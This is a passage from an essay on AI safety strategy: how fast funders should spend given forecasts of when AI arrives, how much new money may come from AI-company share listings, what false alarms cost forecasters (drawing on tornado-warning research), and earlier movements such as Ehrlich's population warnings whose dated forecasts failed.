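4. An S-shaped curve turns preparedness into a chance of success, *Q* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)</sup>), where *S*₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the curve and little at either end.
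5. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AI arrives then, and adds up the results: *U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*)*p*(*t*)e<sup>−*dt*</sup> d*t*. The discount rate *d*, 2 per cent a year, allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest *U*, though it may miss the best one. The table below gives the average share of the fund spent each year from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule the search found. The figure in brackets is the percentage by which that schedule raises *U* compared with spending 4 per cent a year indefinitely. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that the chance of success would have been 25, 10 or 4 per cent if AI had arrived in 2022.

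| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year (gain 38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

The figures for the hard case are the least certain, and elsewhere in the paper the rate for a 2050 median is 6.5 per cent. The best spending rate in the hard case changes most with AI's arrival date, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades can save enough to reach the steep part of the curve. If AI will probably arrive by 2030, the funder can't wait that long, so it spends about a third of its money each year and improves its chances only slightly.

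The medians in the table were 8, 18 and 28 years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. A funder using the table now should compare the number of years away rather than the dates. Ord's 2038 is 12 years away, between the first two columns. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's 2050 is 24 years away, between the last two. Arrival in 2027 would be sooner than any median in the table.

The rates also depend on guesses. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The estimate of the fund's growth has held up worst. Cook and Corlouer assumed 20 per cent a year at first, falling towards 8.5 per cent, because the effective altruism community's wealth had grown from about $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022. The 2022 total included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune, which disappeared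 within weeks of publication. Without it, growth would have been about 6 or 7 per cent a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but Cook and Corlouer still found that the funder should spend faster than its money grows.

In November 2022 they published a further simulation that varied nearly all the inputs at random and allowed the fund to lose value. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the funder could change its rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year before then and 6 per cent afterwards. The simulation used few samples, so these figures are rough too, but they are far below most of the rates in the table, and a constant 4 per cent no longer looks like a big mistake. A funder that doesn't trust its inputs has much weaker grounds for spending 30 per cent a year than the table suggests.

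Other omissions could raise or lower the best spending rate. The model leaves out research funded by others, an omission its creators consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. It also assumes that spending can't delay AI. A funder that backs a campaign for a slowdown does so partly to give its other grants more time to work, and the model leaves out this benefit.

### Saving for a final warning

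A funder might keep money back for a last effort once it knows that AI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer tested this by adding a final warning period in which the funder knows exactly how long is left. If the period lasts six months and the funder can spend 10 per cent of its money in that time, *U* is 36 per cent higher than with no warning, which would raise a 30 per cent chance of success to about 41 per cent. With a year's warning and 20 per cent of the money, *U* is 56 per cent higher than with no warning.

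Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy little during such a period. Doubling research spending would produce less than 4 per cent more research, since only a few people inside the leading company might have the access they needed. Earlier work would make the last effort more productive, because frightened officials and executives would look for organisations they already trusted. In the main model, the prospect of a warning raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which surprised them. Their notes suggest that it would probably lower the rate in the later simulation, so it is unclear how much a funder should save for such a period. But the funder does need a plan for those months and grantees who can carry it out.

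Real warnings are also less clear than those in the model, where the funder never mistakes an ordinary advance for the final warning. The AI Futures Project concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that automated research was likely in 2027, but Tadepalli read the same evidence and did not expect superintelligence that year. A real funder could spend its reserve in response to an ordinary advance, or still be debating the evidence when time ran out.

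Cook and Corlouer also considered a funder who expects AI soon, thinks little can be done in time, and saves for the less likely case in which it arrives late. They found that this is seldom the best plan. It can work if success is very unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes are improbable, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. The reverse strategy, spending heavily now despite expecting AI around 2050, is easier to justify. It may make sense if influence is essential and will soon be lost or become too expensive.

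### The cost of planning for the wrong date

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. The "short" forecast had a median of 2027 and a 75 per cent chance of arrival by 2030. The "medium" forecast, from the prediction site Metaculus, had a median of 2039.

Suppose a funder is nearly certain of the medium forecast, then learns that the short one is right and changes its spending to match. Its chance of success rises by about 40 per cent according to Cook's summary, or 35 per cent in the worked example. If the funder instead starts out nearly certain of the short forecast and switches to the medium one, its chance rises by about 20 per cent. In these examples, which assume medium difficulty, planning for too late a date is therefore a worse mistake than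 planning for too early a date.

If the problem is hard, the order changes, and the largest gains in all of Cook's results go to funders who were wrongly sure of short timelines. They had spent money that might have grown enough to make a difference later. The gains are smallest when the problem is easy, because the funder will probably succeed on any schedule.

Changes of less than 10 percentage points in the funder's confidence make almost no difference, and neither does moving from 40 to 60 per cent. A funder that is undecided between early and late arrival therefore doesn't need to rewrite its budget each time the AI Futures Project updates its forecast. A funder that is nearly certain of either should put more effort into checking its forecast, particularly if it is already spending fast. Cook is less confident in these results than in the original spending rates, and expects the gains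 to be smaller when the inputs are uncertain.

Cook and Corlouer also made a version of the model for resources other than money that a community can build up, such as people, skills and trust. Cook considers this version more useful for individuals and teams. Each year they can add to this capacity or use some of it on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as asking a favour of a policymaker. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best plan used 5 to 10 per cent of capacity a year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it used no more than about 3 per cent. These rates are probably too low for anyone who takes arrival in the next year or two seriously, because the model's probability curve starts at zero and rises slowly. Cook notes that some urgent work also builds capacity, since people gain skills by doing it.

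### What money is worth after AI arrives

Michael Dickens reaches much lower rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* If the median estimate for AI's arrival is around 2050, spending in his best schedule peaks at about 3 per cent a year. If the median is ten years away, the best schedule is to spend 5 per cent a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 per cent a year if AI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a century away, it is to spend nothing for fifty years.

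Much of the difference comes from how Dickens treats leftover money. If AI arrives and is safe, the funder gains a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money it has left, so the model heavily penalises emptying the fund. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and the best schedule then spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions the whole fund. Dickens changed the assumption because a funder with nothing else to buy will obviously spend a lot on safety. The model is also crude about timing, since the funder sets its budget only once every ten years.

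Two funders who agree about timelines could therefore choose very different spending rates because they disagree about what money will be worth afterwards. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why donors might want to pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, and how donors might spend money after superintelligence exists. If MacAskill and Taylor are right, a funder has some reason to hold money back even if it expects advanced AI very soon.

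But AI companies may not be willing to sell that labour. The money would also be worthless to the funder if AI took over, so the funder shouldn't hold back money that could noticeably reduce that risk now. A reserve makes most sense for a fund so large that it can't find enough good safety grants before AI arrives.

### Five years at different rates

Suppose a foundation starts with £100 million, makes its grants at the beginning of each year and earns 5 per cent on the rest. The last column shows what it would have left if its money grew by 20 per cent a year instead, the rate Cook and Corlouer first assumed.

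| Share spent each year | Total grants in five years | Grants in fifth year | Left after five years | Left with 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £16m | £3.2m | £110m | £214m |
| 5% | £25m | £5.0m | £99m | £193m |
| 12% | £52m | £8.7m | £67m | £131m |
| 30% | £89m | £8.8m | £21m | £42m |

If the foundation spends 12 per cent of its money a year, it keeps 67 per cent after five years, and if it spends 30 per cent a year, it keeps 21 per cent. If AI arrives after two years of grants, the foundation will have given £52 million at the faster rate and £23 million at the slower one. But by the fifth year the annual grants are almost equal, and from the sixth they are larger at the slower rate.

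Grantees may find the decline harder than the foundation does. If the foundation spends 30 per cent of its fund each year, its grants fall from £30 million to £8.8 million in four years, a cut of 71 per cent. Organisations that hired enough people to use the first year's money will have to shrink or find other donors. A foundation that chooses this rate should warn its grantees at the start and favour projects that can finish within two or three years. It could also give a smaller, constant amount each year if the work needs steady support more than a fast start.

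### New money from AI companies

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending at most 3 per cent of its money a year. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, gave $80 million to reduce AI risk in 2021, which they thought was no more than 2.6 per cent of what it was likely to set aside for that purpose. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has become more ambitious. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that it gave Redwood Research a single grant of $36 million, nearly half of the 2021 total. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which was open in September 2026, invites founders to start large new safety projects.

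Some smaller funders also make decisions quickly. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Applicants with an idea ready could apply in under an hour and expect a final decision within eight weeks. These examples suggest that money is moving faster, but calculating a spending rate also requires knowing what each funder's assets are worth. For funders that own AI shares, that value can change a great deal within a year.

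Far more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Pollard cites an estimate that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects about $40 billion if OpenAI lists its shares as well. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, one year's giving would equal the $4 billion fund that Cook and Corlouer assumed.

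Nobody knows how much of the new wealth from AI will go to AI safety. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), and the movement favours AI safety. But it also favours global health. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that Coefficient Giving has already promised some of the future proceeds from these investments to buy malaria nets.

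Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) proposes a further fund with 5 per cent of the company's shares, if stockholders approve. The company suggests the fund might give to traditional charities or help workers who lose out because of AI. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups that lobby for AI laws will still need other donors.

If a lot of new money will reach AI safety, existing funders should spend faster now. Suppose the good that grants do grows with the square root of total spending, as in the earlier example of splitting a budget. If the field's yearly spending quadruples, the next pound will do half as much good as it does today, so a funder would have to more than double its money to gain by waiting. Trammell's patient funder saves because the other funders will run out of money. The same reasoning favours spending first when the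 others are about to get much more. The argument is weaker if there are too few good projects to fund today. In that case, a funder should pay people to start some, so that the field can use the new money when it comes.

The size of the windfall also depends on timelines, because Anthropic's fund, like other holdings of AI shares, would be worth most when there was least time to spend it. The board can add another 2 per cent of the company's shares to the fund for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were the listing price, such a rise would increase the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion, while an 80 per cent fall would leave $15 billion.

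In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that large donors outside the companies, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also have a lot of money invested in AI. A crash could therefore hit most of the field's funders at once.

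A comment in Chen's post suggests that this might not matter, because money would be worth much less in such a world. That seems doubtful if the crash meant AI was further away, because Forethought thinks funding has the most leverage when AI is closer to ten years away than two.

Funders can limit the damage from a fall in share prices by selling shares before they promise grants. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in AI shares and spends 12 per cent a year, or $120 million. After the first year's grants it has $880 million, and an 80 per cent fall leaves it with $176 million. To keep its grants at $120 million, it would have to spend 68 per cent of what was left. At its usual 12 per cent, it could give only $21 million. If it had sold enough shares at the start to cover three years of grants, its grantees would have time to adjust. It would miss some of the gains if the shares rose instead,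 but then it would probably have more money than it could spend well.

Timing also matters on a scale of months. As Pollard notes, many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If automated research arrives that year, safety groups that wait for those donations will lose much of the time they have left to use the money. Existing funders could pay for new staff this winter and let the new donors take over later. But the donations may be smaller than expected or go to other causes, so a funder doing this should keep enough in reserve to pay those salaries for another year.

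## What a false alarm costs the people who raised it

A safety group can run out of credibility as well as money, and it risks credibility whenever it warns that transformative AI may arrive soon. If the AI doesn't arrive in the period the group named, the warning becomes a false alarm. Some people therefore keep quiet until they are sure, and by then it may be too late.

### How many false alarms are acceptable

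Weather forecasters use a rule to decide when a warning is worthwhile. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent and *p* the chance of the disaster. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average and taking the precaution costs *C*, so the precaution is worth taking whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help the shepherd boy, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and would prevent a $600 loss, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10 per cent. Even if he judges the odds perfectly, as many as nine in ten of his warnings could be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

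Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, makes the same argument about AI. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as taking the precaution, a warning is worthwhile at any probability above 1 per cent, and up to 99 false alarms for each real disaster are acceptable. Grace objects to the common assumption that a movement has only one chance to raise the alarm. She thinks it would be better to record people's predictions and score them than to denounce anyone who warned of a danger that didn't appear.

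The rule is less clear when one person gives the warning and another bears the burden of the precaution. Suppose a wolf would do the shepherd 100 times as much harm as a false alarm would, but would do the neighbours only ten times as much. At a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, the shepherd is right to call for help and the neighbours are right to stay at home. A safety group that asks a legislator to back an unpopular bill is in the shepherd's position, because the legislator bears most of the political damage. The group has to persuade the legislator that the danger is likely enough to justify backing the bill, given how the two harms compare for the legislator.

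Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that careful people will usually be wrong several times before they are right. His example, in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, is a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient decides the doctor is a fraud. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had never claimed to know which dose would be fatal.

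How much trust a forecaster should lose after a failed warning depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener is evenly split between a forecaster who sees a 2 per cent chance of disaster at each step and a sceptic who sees none. After three steps without a disaster, the listener should still think the forecaster 48.5 per cent likely to be right, which is 0.98³/(0.98³ + 1). If the forecaster had said 90 per cent each time, the figure would be 0.1 per cent.

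The same calculation shows how much credibility a forecaster can lose when people remember only a date. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 27 per cent chance that AI would match top human experts by 2028. Suppose a listener starts out thinking this forecast is as likely to be right as one that rules out the possibility. If AI doesn't reach that level by 2028, the listener should still give Kokotajlo's forecast a 42 per cent chance of being right. A listener who wrongly remembers the forecast as 90 per cent will give it a 9 per cent chance.

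Alexander excuses repeated warnings when there is reason to think the danger is growing. A drug becomes more likely to kill as the dose rises, but a pundit who says before each election that one party will abolish democracy has no reason to think the danger grows every time. He thinks AI is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous however capable it got. People who accuse AI safety advocates of false alarms about earlier models may not accept that premise. For them, each safe model is some evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

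Audiences may also ignore the probability. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities were wrong. Even a successful warning can look false, because people who act on it may prevent the disaster.

### When each false alarm weakens the next warning

Suppose a disaster will happen once in the next ten years and is equally likely in each year. A group's first warning persuades 80 per cent of people to take precautions, and each false alarm reduces the response to the next warning by a tenth. If the group warns every year, 80 per cent respond in the first year, 72 in the second and 31 in the tenth. On average, 52 per cent will respond in the year the disaster comes.

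If the group saves its credibility by saying nothing until year six, the average is only 33 per cent, because nobody is prepared in the first five years. If each false alarm halves the response, the two plans are nearly equal, at about 16 per cent. Waiting never gives a higher average in this example, however quickly people lose trust, because the response declines in the same way once the warnings start, and the warnings cover fewer years.

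The answer changes if most of the risk comes late. In the last two rows of the table, the assumed chance of disaster is 2 per cent in each of the first five years and 18 per cent in each of the last five.

| Risk | Effect of each false alarm | Warn every year | Wait until year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every year | Response falls by a tenth | 52% | 33% |
| Equal in every year | Response halves | 16% | 16% |
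| Mostly in the last five years | Response falls by a tenth | 41% | 59% |
| Mostly in the last five years | Response halves | 4% | 28% |

When the group doesn't know which years are more dangerous, waiting is better mainly if stronger evidence will arrive in time. Suppose the group stays silent until it sees a clear sign that the disaster is due that year, and that such signs are never wrong. Its credibility will be intact when it warns, so it will persuade 80 per cent of people. If the risk is equal in every year and each false alarm cuts the response by a tenth, waiting beats warning every year only if the chance of seeing the sign in time is above 65 per cent. If each false alarm halves the response, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

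Forecasters who issue many warnings can also raise the probability at which they warn. Roulston and Smith call this threshold *p*<sub>w</sub>. In their simplest case, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so half comply when it is 50 per cent and only 1 per cent comply when it is 1 per cent. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and precautions cost almost nothing, warnings prevent a share *p*<sub>w</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>w</sub>²) of the losses. A threshold of 1 per cent prevents about 1 per cent of losses, while the best threshold, 1/√3 or about 58 per cent, prevents 38 per cent. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60 per cent, for its early warnings of severe weather.

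When people were more tolerant of false alarms and a precaution cost a hundredth of the loss, the best threshold for warning them was about 30 per cent. Warning at 30 per cent instead of 1 per cent cut expected costs by more than half. But raising the threshold saved less than 5 per cent when people were very intolerant of false alarms and confident forecasts were rare, because those people responded only to near-certainty, which forecasters seldom had. AI safety groups may well be in this position. A group that waits until it is nearly certain of the year might never give a warning.

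### What happened after false tornado warnings

Roulston and Smith had to assume how quickly false alarms make people stop listening, because this was poorly understood. Researchers can measure it using American tornado warnings, since about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. False alarms and the length of notice had effects of about the same size, so the National Weather Service could not expect to reduce casualties simply by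 warning more or less readily.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked residents directly whether they had acted on warnings, which casualty figures don't show. Between 2008 and 2010 they interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 storms or warnings, within about a month of each. A county's false-alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that were false. For each extra percentage point in that ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 2 per cent lower, and the odds of sheltering were about 5 per cent lower.

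The residents hardly seemed to notice how many warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65 per cent chose 1 or 2, although the official false-alarm ratio was above half in most areas. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues could not explain how a ratio that people didn't perceive had changed their behaviour, and they urged caution about the result. Only 11 per cent of the households they approached took part, and women, white people and the over-65s were overrepresented.

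Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States online in 2016 and matched the answers to five years of county records. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. Residents who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report acting. Fifty-eight per cent expected that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44 per cent expected to be more critical of them.

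These results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which also depend on housing and on how quickly people can reach shelter. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent event, while Lim and colleagues relied on older memories and on what people expected to do. People may forget a warning they ignored, or like to think they would respond sensibly to the next one.

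The south-eastern counties also had unusually similar false-alarm ratios, which makes an effect harder to detect. The ratios averaged 87 to 88 per cent, and about 30 per cent of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. But this can't explain the whole disagreement. Lim and colleagues' margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 0.7 per cent in the odds of acting for each extra percentage point in the false-alarm ratio, whereas Trainor and colleagues had found a fall of 2 per cent. Lim and colleagues also adjusted for the state people lived in, which would hide any effect that comes from differences between states.

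The evidence makes a very steep loss of trust unlikely, at least for tornadoes. The average respondent's county had received about 13 warnings in five years, of which about 11 were false. If each false alarm had halved the share of people who took shelter, almost nobody would still have been doing so. A gradual decline in trust, or one that reverses between storms, fits the evidence better.

People also react differently to one false alarm than to a series of them. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms. But when a hazard has a high false-alarm ratio, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting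 people to act early.

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how people in Carnation, Washington, responded to repeated false alarms from the town's emergency siren. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody had followed. This is only one town, but its residents heard the same loud signal every time, with no indication of how likely the danger was.

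### Experiments with probabilities and advice

Experiments can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had student volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of pretend money and an untreated frost cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. A computer advised the students when to salt, using a different threshold for each group. The results cover 354 students, who each made 60 decisions.

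| Computer advised salting at | False alarms | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 68% | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.6 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.7 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.8 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students acted as the computer advised no more often than a group without advice would have. Students trusted the computer least when it gave the most false alarms. But the group with the fewest false alarms complied least, perhaps because the computer had not warned them of 11 of the 18 frosts.

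Some students also saw the probability of frost. At the correct threshold of 20 per cent, this raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. The lowest possible cost was $920. For students who did not see the probability, raising the threshold to 30 per cent, which meant fewer warnings, made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance.

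*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) compared probabilities with firm recommendations in a game of 100 rounds. In each round, players could risk losing 100 tokens or pay to avoid the risk. For half the players in the main study, avoiding it cost 75 tokens, so paying made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75 per cent. For the other half, it cost 25. Each player saw the probability, a recommendation, both or neither.

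Recommendations worked better than probabilities when players should stick to their usual choice, but worse when they should depart from it. A flat recommendation sounds certain, so players lost more trust when following it turned out to have been unnecessary. Giving players both kept most of the benefits of each. In a second study, explaining how the recommendations were calculated was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities. This matters for AI because safety groups usually ask people to change course, and recommendations alone did worse in that situation.

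The students in both experiments could lose only small sums and learned the result straight after each decision. The experiments show that people can use probabilities when they are presented clearly. It is less certain that a minister who hears "20 per cent by 2028" will remember the probability as well as the date.

### When a near miss makes people feel safe

A false alarm can make the forecaster look unreliable and the danger look smaller. Psychologists have studied this with near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) argues that hearing about earlier near misses can lead people to underestimate the risk and do less to protect themselves.

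The effect depends on how people interpret the event. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may decide that the city is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people made riskier decisions when they saw near misses as disasters that did not occur. Much of the research on hurricanes has used imaginary storms, so the effect may be weaker or stronger when people have to protect their own homes.

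An AI system that escapes from a test and does no damage could produce the same disagreement. One official may conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and another that the developer was lucky. A safety group that had warned of such escapes should say which conclusion the evidence supports, even if it shows that luck played little part. The group should also explain what would have happened if the system had reached a more important target.

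### How far the evidence applies to AI warnings

Warnings about transformative AI are rarer than tornado warnings, and they come from many groups with no official standing rather than from an official source. They can also take years to check, whereas people learn within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right. No legislator will hear enough AI warnings to estimate a false-alarm ratio, so one prominent failure may count for more than it would in a long record. Earlier movements that wrongly predicted an event by a particular date are a closer comparison than tornado warnings.

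Acting on an AI warning is also much more disruptive than sheltering from a tornado. Someone who shelters from a tornado that never comes loses part of an afternoon, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when a warning proved false. A company that delayed a product, or a minister who spent a year on an emergency law, is unlikely to feel grateful. Grace's figure of 99 acceptable false alarms depends on each precaution doing only a hundredth as much harm as the disaster. That ratio may be reasonable for testing a model before its release, but a long pause in AI development would have to prevent a much larger or more probable loss to be justified.

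People may also dismiss an AI warning as false before the period it covers is over. Tornado warnings reduced casualties when issued up to about 15 minutes ahead, but longer notice was associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people saw no tornado and assumed that the danger had passed. A group that warns in 2026 about the next ten years faces the same problem over a much longer period.

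People will also disagree about whether an AI warning came true. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a justified warning of something that then did not happen as predicted, and 35 per cent described a warning that had no good basis. Some in the second group thought that forecasters had lied. Transformative AI has no agreed test, so critics could dismiss a forecast that AI would automate research as false even if AI had taken over most research work. A group can limit such disputes by saying beforehand what would count as a failure, and by explaining afterwards why a failed forecast had seemed reasonable.

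The experimental findings about how to present a warning probably apply more widely than the size of any effect found for tornado warnings. A safety group can state both a probability and the action it recommends. It will still lose some credibility when nothing happens, but listeners will have less reason to treat a 20 per cent chance as a failed prediction.

Keeping quiet can also damage trust. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and colleagues that found both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. If a safety group privately thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster within two years but says nothing, and the disaster catches officials unprepared, they will have good reason to ask why the group didn't tell them.

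## Movements that gave their warnings too early or with the wrong date

Several public movements have warned of a disaster by a particular year, and the year passed without one. For each movement, we can ask what it forecast and for when, what it risked on the forecast, what happened, what damage the failure did, and whether the underlying danger was real.

### The Population Bomb

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist little known outside his field, published *The Population Bomb* in May 1968. The head of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had asked for a book in a hurry, hoping to influence that year's presidential election. Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote the first draft in about three weeks, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. In the prologue, quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse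 Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Later editions moved the famines to the 1980s, according to Cambridge Blog (2017).

Elsewhere in the book, Ehrlich called his scenarios possibilities, not predictions, but he was less careful in public. In 1970 he told CBS News that the end would come within 15 years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity. The book sold more than two million copies, and he appeared on *The Tonight Show* over 20 times. He had staked his own reputation on the forecast, and to some extent that of Zero Population Growth, an advocacy group he served as first president.

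The economist Stephen Devereux counted four to five million famine deaths in the 1970s, most of them caused by war. Ehrlich's figure was at least forty times too high. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, but the share of people who go hungry has fallen from about one in four to one in ten, largely because farmers adopted better seeds, fertilisers and irrigation.

Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had written that no crash programme could prevent them. If he had written that hundreds of millions would starve unless harvests improved, the better harvests would not have contradicted him.

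Ehrlich died in March 2026, and the *New York Times* obituary called his forecasts premature. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) objects that they were wrong, since famines killed only 1.1 million people in the 2010s. Ehrlich had told Smithsonian magazine that the fall in hunger was a temporary reprieve. He may still be right about that, but nobody can check a forecast if the forecaster can always answer "not yet".

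Ehrlich's best-known failure was a bet he lost to the economist Julian Simon. Simon believed that human ingenuity would overcome scarcity, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to name raw materials that would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made a notional purchase of $1,000 worth. If the metals cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. All five became cheaper. The Cato Institute records that Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the metals had lost about 58 per cent of their real value.

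Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend of Ehrlich's, notes that Simon would have lost in some other decades. It also argues that the bet tested the wrong thing. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so companies look for more of it or find a substitute. Nobody buys or sells a stable climate, so no price rises when it is lost. Ehrlich later admitted he had not known enough economics when he accepted the bet. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends from 1994 to 2004, including carbon dioxide levels, temperatures and the number of species. Simon refused, saying the trends had too little to do with human welfare.

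By then the first bet had already damaged Ehrlich's credibility, and nearly every obituary mentioned it. He had risked a few hundred dollars and a great deal of credibility on metal prices, which were never the main reason to worry about population.

The people who suffered most from the alarm about population had made no forecasts. Smithsonian magazine describes how the alarm, to which Ehrlich contributed, encouraged coercive programmes in poor countries. In many Indian states, people had to accept sterilisation to get water, ration cards or medical care, and India sterilised about eight million people in one year in the mid-1970s. China forced millions of women to have abortions or be sterilised under its one-child policy.

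Ehrlich wanted the United States to press other governments to run vasectomy campaigns, though he did not call for the brutality that followed. *A long fuse*, an article in The Conversation by a historian of population debates, says he also accepted that compulsory sterilisation might be necessary. It is hard to say how much of the coercion he caused, because others had raised the same alarm since the 1940s and governments had reasons of their own. A government that acts on a wrong forecast can end its sterilisation programme, but it can't give people back the children they would have had. Measures that can't be undone therefore need much stronger evidence than those a government can drop the following year.

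### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, flu spread through Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit died, and blood tests later showed that the virus had infected more than 200 recruits. It resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. Leading specialists believed a pandemic always followed the appearance of a strain this different from recent ones, and some thought pandemics came every 11 years, which made the next one due by about 1979.

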